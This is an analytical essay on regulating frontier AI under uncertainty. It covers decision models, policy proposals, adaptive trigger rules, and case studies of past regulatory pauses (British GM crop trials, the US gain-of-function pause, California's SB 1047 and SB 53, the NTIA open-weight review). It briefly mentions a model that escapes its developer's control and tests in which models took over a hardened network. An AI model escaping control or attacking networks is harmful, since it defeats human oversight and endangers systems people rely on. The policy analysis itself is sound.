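Keeping disclosure after a reassuring result adds 0.45 to the expected loss, but it reduces the damage from a missed danger by about a third. Starting with approval adds another 0.32 and more than halves the maximum regret. These last two figures assume that an agency could run an approval scheme from the first day and that politicians would relax it after a reassuring result. If they never relaxed it, the expected loss would be 16.

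### Testing rules against many futures

Robust decision making is a method for finding a plan that works acceptably in many possible futures, without requiring agreement on which is most likely. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, contrasts it with "predict-then-act" planning. Needing an agreed forecast tends to lead to gridlock when planners disagree and overconfidence when they agree. With robust decision making, analysts test each candidate rule under hundreds of combinations of assumptions, find the conditions under which it fails, and revise it.

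In the small example, the adaptive rule that begins and continues with disclosure has a lower expected loss than all three fixed rules whenever the chance of large help is between about 6% and 43%. An expert who puts that chance at 10% and another who puts it at 40% would want different fixed rules, but both could support this adaptive one.

If all the harm from large help came in the first year, the adaptive rule would switch to approval too late. Its expected loss would rise to 15.2, worse than the 14.4 for permanent disclosure. The version that starts with approval would do much better, at 9.1. A regulator that ran this test would learn that it needs to know how soon the harm could arrive.

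The method requires a range for each assumption, a model that links rules to outcomes, and a decision about what counts as acceptable. Analysts choose which futures to simulate, so the share in which a rule succeeds is not its probability of success. A rule could succeed in 900 out of 1,000 futures and still fail in the most likely one. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a lighter version, in which public bodies choose rules that should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or speeds up. Nobody has yet tested that framework in practice.

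### Mistakes that are hard to undo

Irreversibility can justify caution even for a government that cares only about averages. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one that might prove harmful. If a disaster reveals the harm, some sectors will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology only when

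gain now > μ × λ × η × lasting loss

where μ is the probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which a harmful technology would cause the disaster, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back.

Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so more sectors should adopt over time, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. But μ falls slowly. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, μ starts at 20% and the disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After one year without a disaster, μ is still about 19%, and after 20 years it is about 8%. If half of the sectors cannot switch back and damages range from one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years.

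In the model, faster growth in the new technology can slow its adoption. If the technology grows by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth makes the technology more valuable, but a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, and a delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Faster growth slows adoption only if the damage would exceed the technology's output. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

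Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the inputs, so these dates are not a timetable for AI. Their more practical finding is about which sectors adopt the technology first. Companies bear only part of the damage they cause, and the most dangerous uses may be among the most profitable. A single tax on the technology would slow adoption in every sector without changing the order. A government can do better than having no policy by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low, while allowing it in the others.

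All this assumes that society learns at the same rate however little it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and also considers the opposite case, in which society discovers harms only by using the technology.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system brings a benefit of 1 unit in each of two periods, but does 4 units of damage in each if it is harmful. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If the chance of harm is 35%, the system loses an average of 0.4 in the first period, so a government that expected to learn nothing would forbid it. But if full use would reveal the truth and the government could then withdraw the system, the second period would be worth an average of 0.59. Allowing the system would then be better, because the later gain exceeds the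 early loss. If the government could not withdraw the system, it should forbid it. At a lower risk, such as 20%, it should allow full use of a system it can withdraw and only partial use of one it cannot.

The two models therefore suit different unknowns. Gans notes that laboratory tests work well where the conditions resemble real use, as they often do for medicines, and less well where the effects depend on how people respond. In schools, for example, AI might discourage students at first but later give them personalised teaching. A government can best learn about such effects by allowing some use and watching closely. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments over a pause, while there is still time to limit the damage. But nobody should wait for use to reveal whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Developers also cannot withdraw a model's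 weights once they have published them.

### What people propose for AI

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate well later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". Governments would gather information from developers, protect whistleblowers, hire experts, test models and help secure them against theft. The strategy is radical in how much it would spend. Because advanced AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, they would fund a measure even if it had a 95% chance of wasting the money.

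A government that is able to act still has to decide when to act, as a reader pointed out in reply to a summary by Bullock (2026). People who expect danger soon would add that models remain largely unrestricted in the meantime. Winter and Bullock answer that their measures are compatible with stricter ones and, unlike a moratorium, could become law in the near future. That is a good reason to adopt the measures, but it leaves open what should come next.

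Others worry that officials with new powers will be too eager to use them. Winter and Bullock rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because governments might abuse them. In the earlier example, a power to suspend releases had a downside of 1 unit and a benefit of 40, so it was worth having if the chance of a dangerous jump was above 2.5%. Someone who worries about overuse might put the downside at 8, and would then want the power only if that chance were above 20%.

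If-then commitments deal with timing by specifying in advance what will prompt action. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP proposes turning that vague request into a conditional rule, under which officials would identify the kinds of automated research that could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences or wider use of existing AI. People who disagree about whether AI will ever reach a threshold can still agree on what should happen if it does.

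Thresholds are hard to set, though. Mengesha warns that false alarms create pressure to relax the standards, while missed alarms let harm build up. Developers' own triggers mostly cover one type of hazard within one company. They do not cover, for example, a model that escapes its developer's control but cannot improve itself further. Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would all file their plans for the same scenarios. The body running it could look for gaps between the plans, and a company that failed to act as promised might forfeit a bond. No such registry exists yet, so its effect on companies is unknown.

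IFP also proposes starting with measures that governments are unlikely to regret. These should target serious and irreversible harms and impose little burden if the danger proves small. They should also avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, putting cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or creating an agency that is easy to misuse. One example is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body.

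"Low-regret" can mislead because it usually refers to only one of the two possible mistakes. In the example, testing and disclosure looks like a low-regret rule because its regret is just 3 units if the help is small, but its regret is 40 if the help is large. IFP would reply that its measures prepare for stronger action, which is reasonable as long as somebody has decided what would trigger it.

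Narayanan and Kapoor prioritise resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They favour policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions prove wrong. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, which would make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI. Hospitals and schools could get help to find and fix weaknesses in their networks. Narayanan and Kapoor think that confining powerful AI to a few companies is a brittle policy, because a single leak or a cheaper training method could defeat it.

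The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that a profound jump in AI's abilities is likely within two to ten years, which could leave too little time to strengthen defences. Kapoor and Narayanan concede a related weakness in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which is that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate and the US government is not good at that. They respond that restrictions provide only a few months before open models catch up, so the urgent task is to use those months to build defences.

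That essay, from May 2026, points out that defenders coped with earlier automated tools that found software flaws faster than any human. In later AISI tests, models took over a hardened network without help, which makes the comparison less reassuring and repairing weak networks more urgent. Relying on resilience is least convincing for a disaster from which nobody could recover.

Such disasters are the main argument for precaution or a halt. Tokson thinks a flexible, wait-and-see approach could delay restrictions until it is too late. A 2023 open letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to write protocols that would make such systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Winter and Bullock object that if democracies stopped, authoritarian states would almost certainly continue, so the overall risk might not fall. Supporters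 of a halt can reply that this is a reason for an international agreement that countries can verify. IFP wants the United States to develop the verification technology, although it doesn't recommend a halt now.

These positions overlap more than their labels suggest, since nearly all of their supporters want better information and more expertise in government. They disagree mainly about how much warning there will be before serious harm, and whether society could recover from the first big mistake. Someone who expects years of warning can rely on preparation and resilience, while someone who expects none has to support restricting AI in advance.

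### What makes an adaptive rule work

An adaptive rule for the biology example might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A laboratory trial of current models, with at least an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of success, finds a doubling or more |
| Decider | The head of the AI agency, within 14 days of the result |
| Response | Approval before release, under powers that legislators have already granted |
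| If there is no result within a year | Approval applies until there is one |
| Loosening | Approval ends if two later trials find no such effect |

Existing laws seldom specify what would trigger a revision. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compared four AI governance frameworks from the United States, China and the EU. All of them could be revised, but none specified what information would prompt a revision. Kolt and colleagues do not consider this entirely a fault, since no rule can anticipate every situation. An agency can keep a general power to respond to surprises and still set triggers for known dangers.

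A trigger also has to keep measuring the right thing. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They would let an agency update such definitions, because legislators would have to pass a new bill for each change. The agency needs clear authority to make these updates, since the US Supreme Court has recently limited how much power Congress can delegate.

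Officials will find it harder to ignore an unwelcome result if one named person must decide by a deadline. They should also publish their reasoning in advance. Mengesha argues that outsiders need to see both the warning sign and how an organisation will get from it to an action.

The longer the government waits to act after the trigger, the less benefit the trigger provides. In the example, each year of delay after a "large" result from the study adds about 1.1 to the expected loss. After four years, the government would have done no better than with permanent disclosure. It would avoid most of this delay by drafting the approval rules, training staff and rehearsing the decision while the study is under way.

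The entry for a missing result affects companies' incentives. If the disclosure requirement stayed in place until the study finished, a developer that disliked the approval requirement would gain by withholding its models from the researchers. Requiring approval when the study is late gives that developer a reason to help finish it.

Finally, there must be enough time to act between the trigger and the harm. News of the Medicare breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. A rule triggered by such reports could not stop harm that spreads within weeks. Kolt and colleagues draw a comparison with pandemics, where closing borders early with poor information can achieve more than closing them later with good information.

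The same problem arises with hacking, where open models trail the best closed ones by perhaps four to six months. A government that needs a year to strengthen its hospitals' networks cannot wait for an open model to pass a test like Zero Energy. Even waiting for a closed model to pass would leave too little time, so the trigger has to be an earlier sign, such as a closed model completing half the test.

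## What happened when governments paused to find out

Governments have sometimes put off a decision until they knew more. Britain did so over genetically modified (GM) crops, the United States over certain virus experiments and later over open-weight AI models, and California over its first AI safety bill. These four cases were hand-picked, so they can show how waiting works or fails, but not how often.

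### Britain's farm-scale trials

In 1998 English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, raised concerns about GM crops that could survive powerful weedkillers. Farmers could spray a whole field of these crops and kill almost every other plant, leaving less food for insects and birds. The government agreed to test this before any commercial planting.

Farmers sowed half of each trial field with a conventional variety and half with a GM one, so that soil, weather and farmer were much the same for both. Researchers then counted the weeds and invertebrates in each half. *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, which reused the data, lists 266 fields: 68 of maize, 66 of beet, 67 of spring oilseed rape and 65 of winter oilseed rape. According to Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament, the ecological work cost the government £5.9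 million over four years, or about £22,000 a field, and the companies involved paid for the rest.

Scientists published the results for the three spring-sown crops in October 2003. *Mixed results in GM crop trial* (Walgate) reported that GM beet and oilseed rape reduced biodiversity in and around the fields, while GM maize increased it. The following January, the government's scientific advisers warned that growing the beet and rape as they were grown in the trials would harm wild plants on farmland (Times Higher Education, *UK government advisors identify adverse environmental effects in GM crop trial*, 2004).

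In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that Britain would oppose commercial growing of the GM beet and rape anywhere in the EU under the methods used in the trials (Hansard, 2004). It would accept the maize only if farmers grew it as in the trials, or in some other way that did not harm the environment. The companies would also have to monitor weedkiller use on conventional maize, and submit new evidence if they wanted to renew their EU consent in 2006.

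The trials probably changed the decision on beet and rape. A separate official review had found no scientific case for banning all GM crops and no verified harm from eating them, so without the trials the government would have had weaker grounds for refusing those two crops. The trials also showed, outside their original question, that the best and worst crops for wildlife were both conventional. Beckett noted that the government had far less control over how farmers managed conventional crops, although the effects could be just as far-reaching.

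Critics attacked the maize result because many of the conventional plots had received atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was phasing out. GM maize may have looked good only by comparison with a practice that was about to end. Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee concluded that the results were not adequate grounds for approval, and the government announced its approval four days later, according to Farmers Weekly's *Committee slams GM decision*. The scientific advisers defended the trials in ACRE's *Response to the report of the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee* (2004). They cited a new analysis, which found that conventional fields managed without atrazine or related chemicals had about the same effect on weeds as GM maize. If that was right, GM maize had lost its advantage over conventional maize but was no worse, so the case for allowing it still held. ACRE accepted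 that it needed more information about this.

The two committees also disagreed about how long to wait. The MPs wanted trials of at least four years, to catch effects that build up slowly. ACRE thought monitoring after approval would be enough, because the government could revoke a consent and withdraw the seed. Andrew George, an opposition MP, thought the decision was probably irreversible.

Critics also complained that the trials were too narrow, since they measured how weed control affected wildlife and did not compare yields. In 2001 the government's own biotechnology commission warned that the trials could not settle whether to grow the crops commercially, because ethical, strategic and economic questions mattered too (Farmers Weekly, *Farm-scale GM trials not enough*, 2001). The government responded by commissioning the science review, an economic study and a public debate. The economic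 study found only small benefits for British farmers from the crops then available, and the debate revealed general unease. John Whittingdale, another opposition MP, said that 90% of the public had opposed commercial growing in the debate and asked what its point had been. Beckett replied that nobody had intended it as a referendum.

Nobody grew the maize, because Bayer, the only company with authorisation, abandoned it three weeks after Beckett's announcement. In its statement, Bayer mentioned the government's constraints on the approval, according to Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*.

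### The American pause on virus research

In 2011 a US advisory board reviewed two studies in which scientists had altered a deadly bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Such gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger traits. It may help scientists prepare for a pandemic, but it could also start one if a virus escaped. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause had no fixed end date and would last until the government adopted a new policy.

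The government hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon produced a 1,001-page draft within nine months under a $1.1 million contract, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The final version followed in April 2016.

The study helped separate the worrying experiments from the rest. The NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a draft by members of the advisory board, explains that only some changes to a virus raised the risk from a laboratory accident five- to tenfold or more. Making seasonal flu strains grow faster for vaccine production posed little risk and had benefits that no other method could provide.

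However, the study could not establish how likely a disastrous accident was. The government had asked for absolute risk, and Gryphon could supply only relative risk, as two of its staff explain in Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents*. An official who knows only that altering a virus raises the risk tenfold cannot tell whether to fund the experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experiment is worth funding only if its yearly chance of starting a pandemic is below 1 in 100,000. A tenfold increase leaves the experiment well below that threshold if the unaltered virus carries a chance of 1 in 10 million, but takes it well above if the unaltered virus carries a chance of 1 in 200,000.

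The results also depended on the choice of comparison, as they had with atrazine. For pandemic flu, no alteration seemed to add much risk because Gryphon's baseline was the 1918 strain, which is already extremely dangerous. The study also didn't quantify the benefits, so nobody could compare them directly with the risks.

Much of the missing information was obtainable. Human error was the largest source of risk, yet Gryphon found only one set of error measurements taken in biological laboratories and had to borrow rates from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and near misses, and did not know how many high-containment laboratories it had. But the government had commissioned an analysis of existing evidence, and nobody used the pause to collect these data.

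The advisory board recommended extra review for the most dangerous experiments and suggested that the government consider a system for recording accidents. White House guidance in January 2017 called for the extra review but, according to Ritterson and Casagrande, did not address the missing data. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted its own version that December and ended its pause after 38 months. Its reviewers had to consider whether the new virus was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether a safer method existed and whether the potential benefits justified the risks. The study had been unable to weigh benefits against risks, so the policy left reviewers to judge this case by case.

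The department then reviewed only four proposals in about seven years (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*). It approved two with changes, funded the less risky part of another and rejected the fourth. Yet when biosafety professionals were asked in a survey whether their institutions did research that might create pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, 63 of 361 answers were yes. Epstein concludes that either many respondents misunderstood the definition or the policy was missing most of the research it was meant to cover.

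The dispute has since returned. A 2025 executive order led to a new suspension, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, prohibits federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. An independent panel will review borderline proposals. The ban does not cover privately funded research or, in most cases, work done purely on computers, including the design of new biological agents. Six months earlier, *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, had found no broad agreement on how far such research had directly led to vaccines or treatments. The government had changed its decision more than a decade after the first pause, while important parts of the original question remained open.

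### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 would have required audits and a "kill switch", and barred the largest developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models although smaller ones might be as dangerous, ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, and asked three academic leaders for a report.

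The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out nine months later and found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. In February 2025, for example, Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards against weapons misuse. But experts still disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly or extremely fast, and whether society-wide harm was months or decades away.

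Bommasani and colleagues left those disputes unsettled, but argued that evidence should include historical comparisons, modelling and simulation as well as harm that has already happened. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The principle is sound, but the comparison overstates how well AI researchers can predict harm. Physicists can predict an explosion from well-tested theory, while AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a new model will do.

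The report took no position on any bill. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, was already sponsoring SB 53, which at first covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025, he used the report to add requirements to publish safety information and report incidents. Newsom signed SB 53 in September, a year after vetoing SB 1047.

| Objection to SB 1047 | Position in the California report | Treatment in SB 53 | Gap closed? |
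|---|---|---|---|
| It might miss smaller dangerous models | Thresholds are imperfect but necessary, and should change over time | Keeps a compute threshold, with yearly advice on updating it | No, bypassed |
| It ignored where people use a model | Thresholds could also reflect a model's effects, such as its number of users | Still defines its scope by the model and its developer | No, bypassed |
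| Its standards were too strict for basic functions | Transparency, incident reporting and outside assessment can improve the evidence | Drops the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on risky releases | Avoided by choosing lighter duties |
| It lacked an empirical analysis of AI's direction | Evidence of serious risks is growing, but experts still disagree | Requires developers to produce more evidence | Partly |

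California mainly dealt with its lack of evidence by choosing a rule that needed less of it. That was reasonable, but it leaves unclear how much the report contributed. A disclosure duty was easy to justify in 2024, and most of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 would have been weaker against one. The report may have done more to build political agreement than to answer a scientific question. Meanwhile, California had no disclosure duty in force during 2025, when developers first decided that they could not rule out their models helping novices make weapons.

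The report had also favoured outside assessment, which SB 53 does not require. The state returned to the subject only in 2026, with its framework for independent audits.

### The review of open-weight models

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the US Commerce Department 270 days to report on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. Its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, received more than 300 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones, so it recommended none at that time.

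The agency recommended that officials first study marginal risk, measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, and develop indicators of danger with thresholds for action. They should then evaluate the evidence and, if necessary, restrict access to some models' weights. This is close to an adaptive rule, but it could not operate as one because the report set no threshold itself, gave no date for a second decision, and could not compel developers to supply the evidence.

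President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July his administration published an action plan that encouraged open-weight models. Some of the measurement has continued. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests comparing open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models. Britain's AISI has measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. But officials cannot tell from that gap whether to restrict anything, because the 2024 report does not specify how small a gap would be too small.

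### Why some pauses were more useful

| | GM crops | Virus research | California | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Work done** | Field trials costing the government £5.9 million over four years | A $1.1 million study, within a 38-month pause | Nine months of academics' work | Nine months of officials' work |
| **Question tied to an option?** | Yes, for each crop | Loosely | No, it covered AI policy in general | Yes, but with no threshold |
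| **Deadline?** | A planned series of trials | None for ending the pause | None in law, though the legislative session supplied one | For the report, but not for a later decision |
| **Who held the data?** | Researchers collected them | Often nobody | Mostly developers | Mostly developers, and often nobody for use after release |
| **Effect on the decision** | Two crops refused, one allowed with conditions | Narrower rules, later replaced by a funding ban | A lighter law | No restrictions |

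The British trials were useful partly because either answer led to an obvious action. If a GM crop was worse for wildlife than the conventional crop, the government could oppose it, and if not, one objection to it would disappear. Critics thought the trials were too narrow, but a broader trial would not have helped with the ethical and economic questions. The government was right to study those separately, though it could have explained beforehand how it would weigh the answers.

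The rule in force during each pause also affected who wanted the pause to end. GM companies could not sell their seed in Britain until the trials were over, which gave them a reason to cooperate and share the cost. Virologists likewise went without funding until the government had a policy. But developers of open-weight models could keep publishing while the evidence was missing, so they had little to gain from producing results that might lead to restrictions.

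Some unknowns also need new data, which a review of existing evidence cannot supply. Ritterson and Casagrande estimated that $5 million a year would do much to fill the gaps in laboratory safety research. That would have been about $16 million over the 38 months of the virus pause. Even with that funding, researchers might not have been able to calculate the chance of a pandemic, because the worst accidents are so rare. But dropped samples, faulty equipment and ignored alarms are common enough to count, and the government could have started counting them in 2014.
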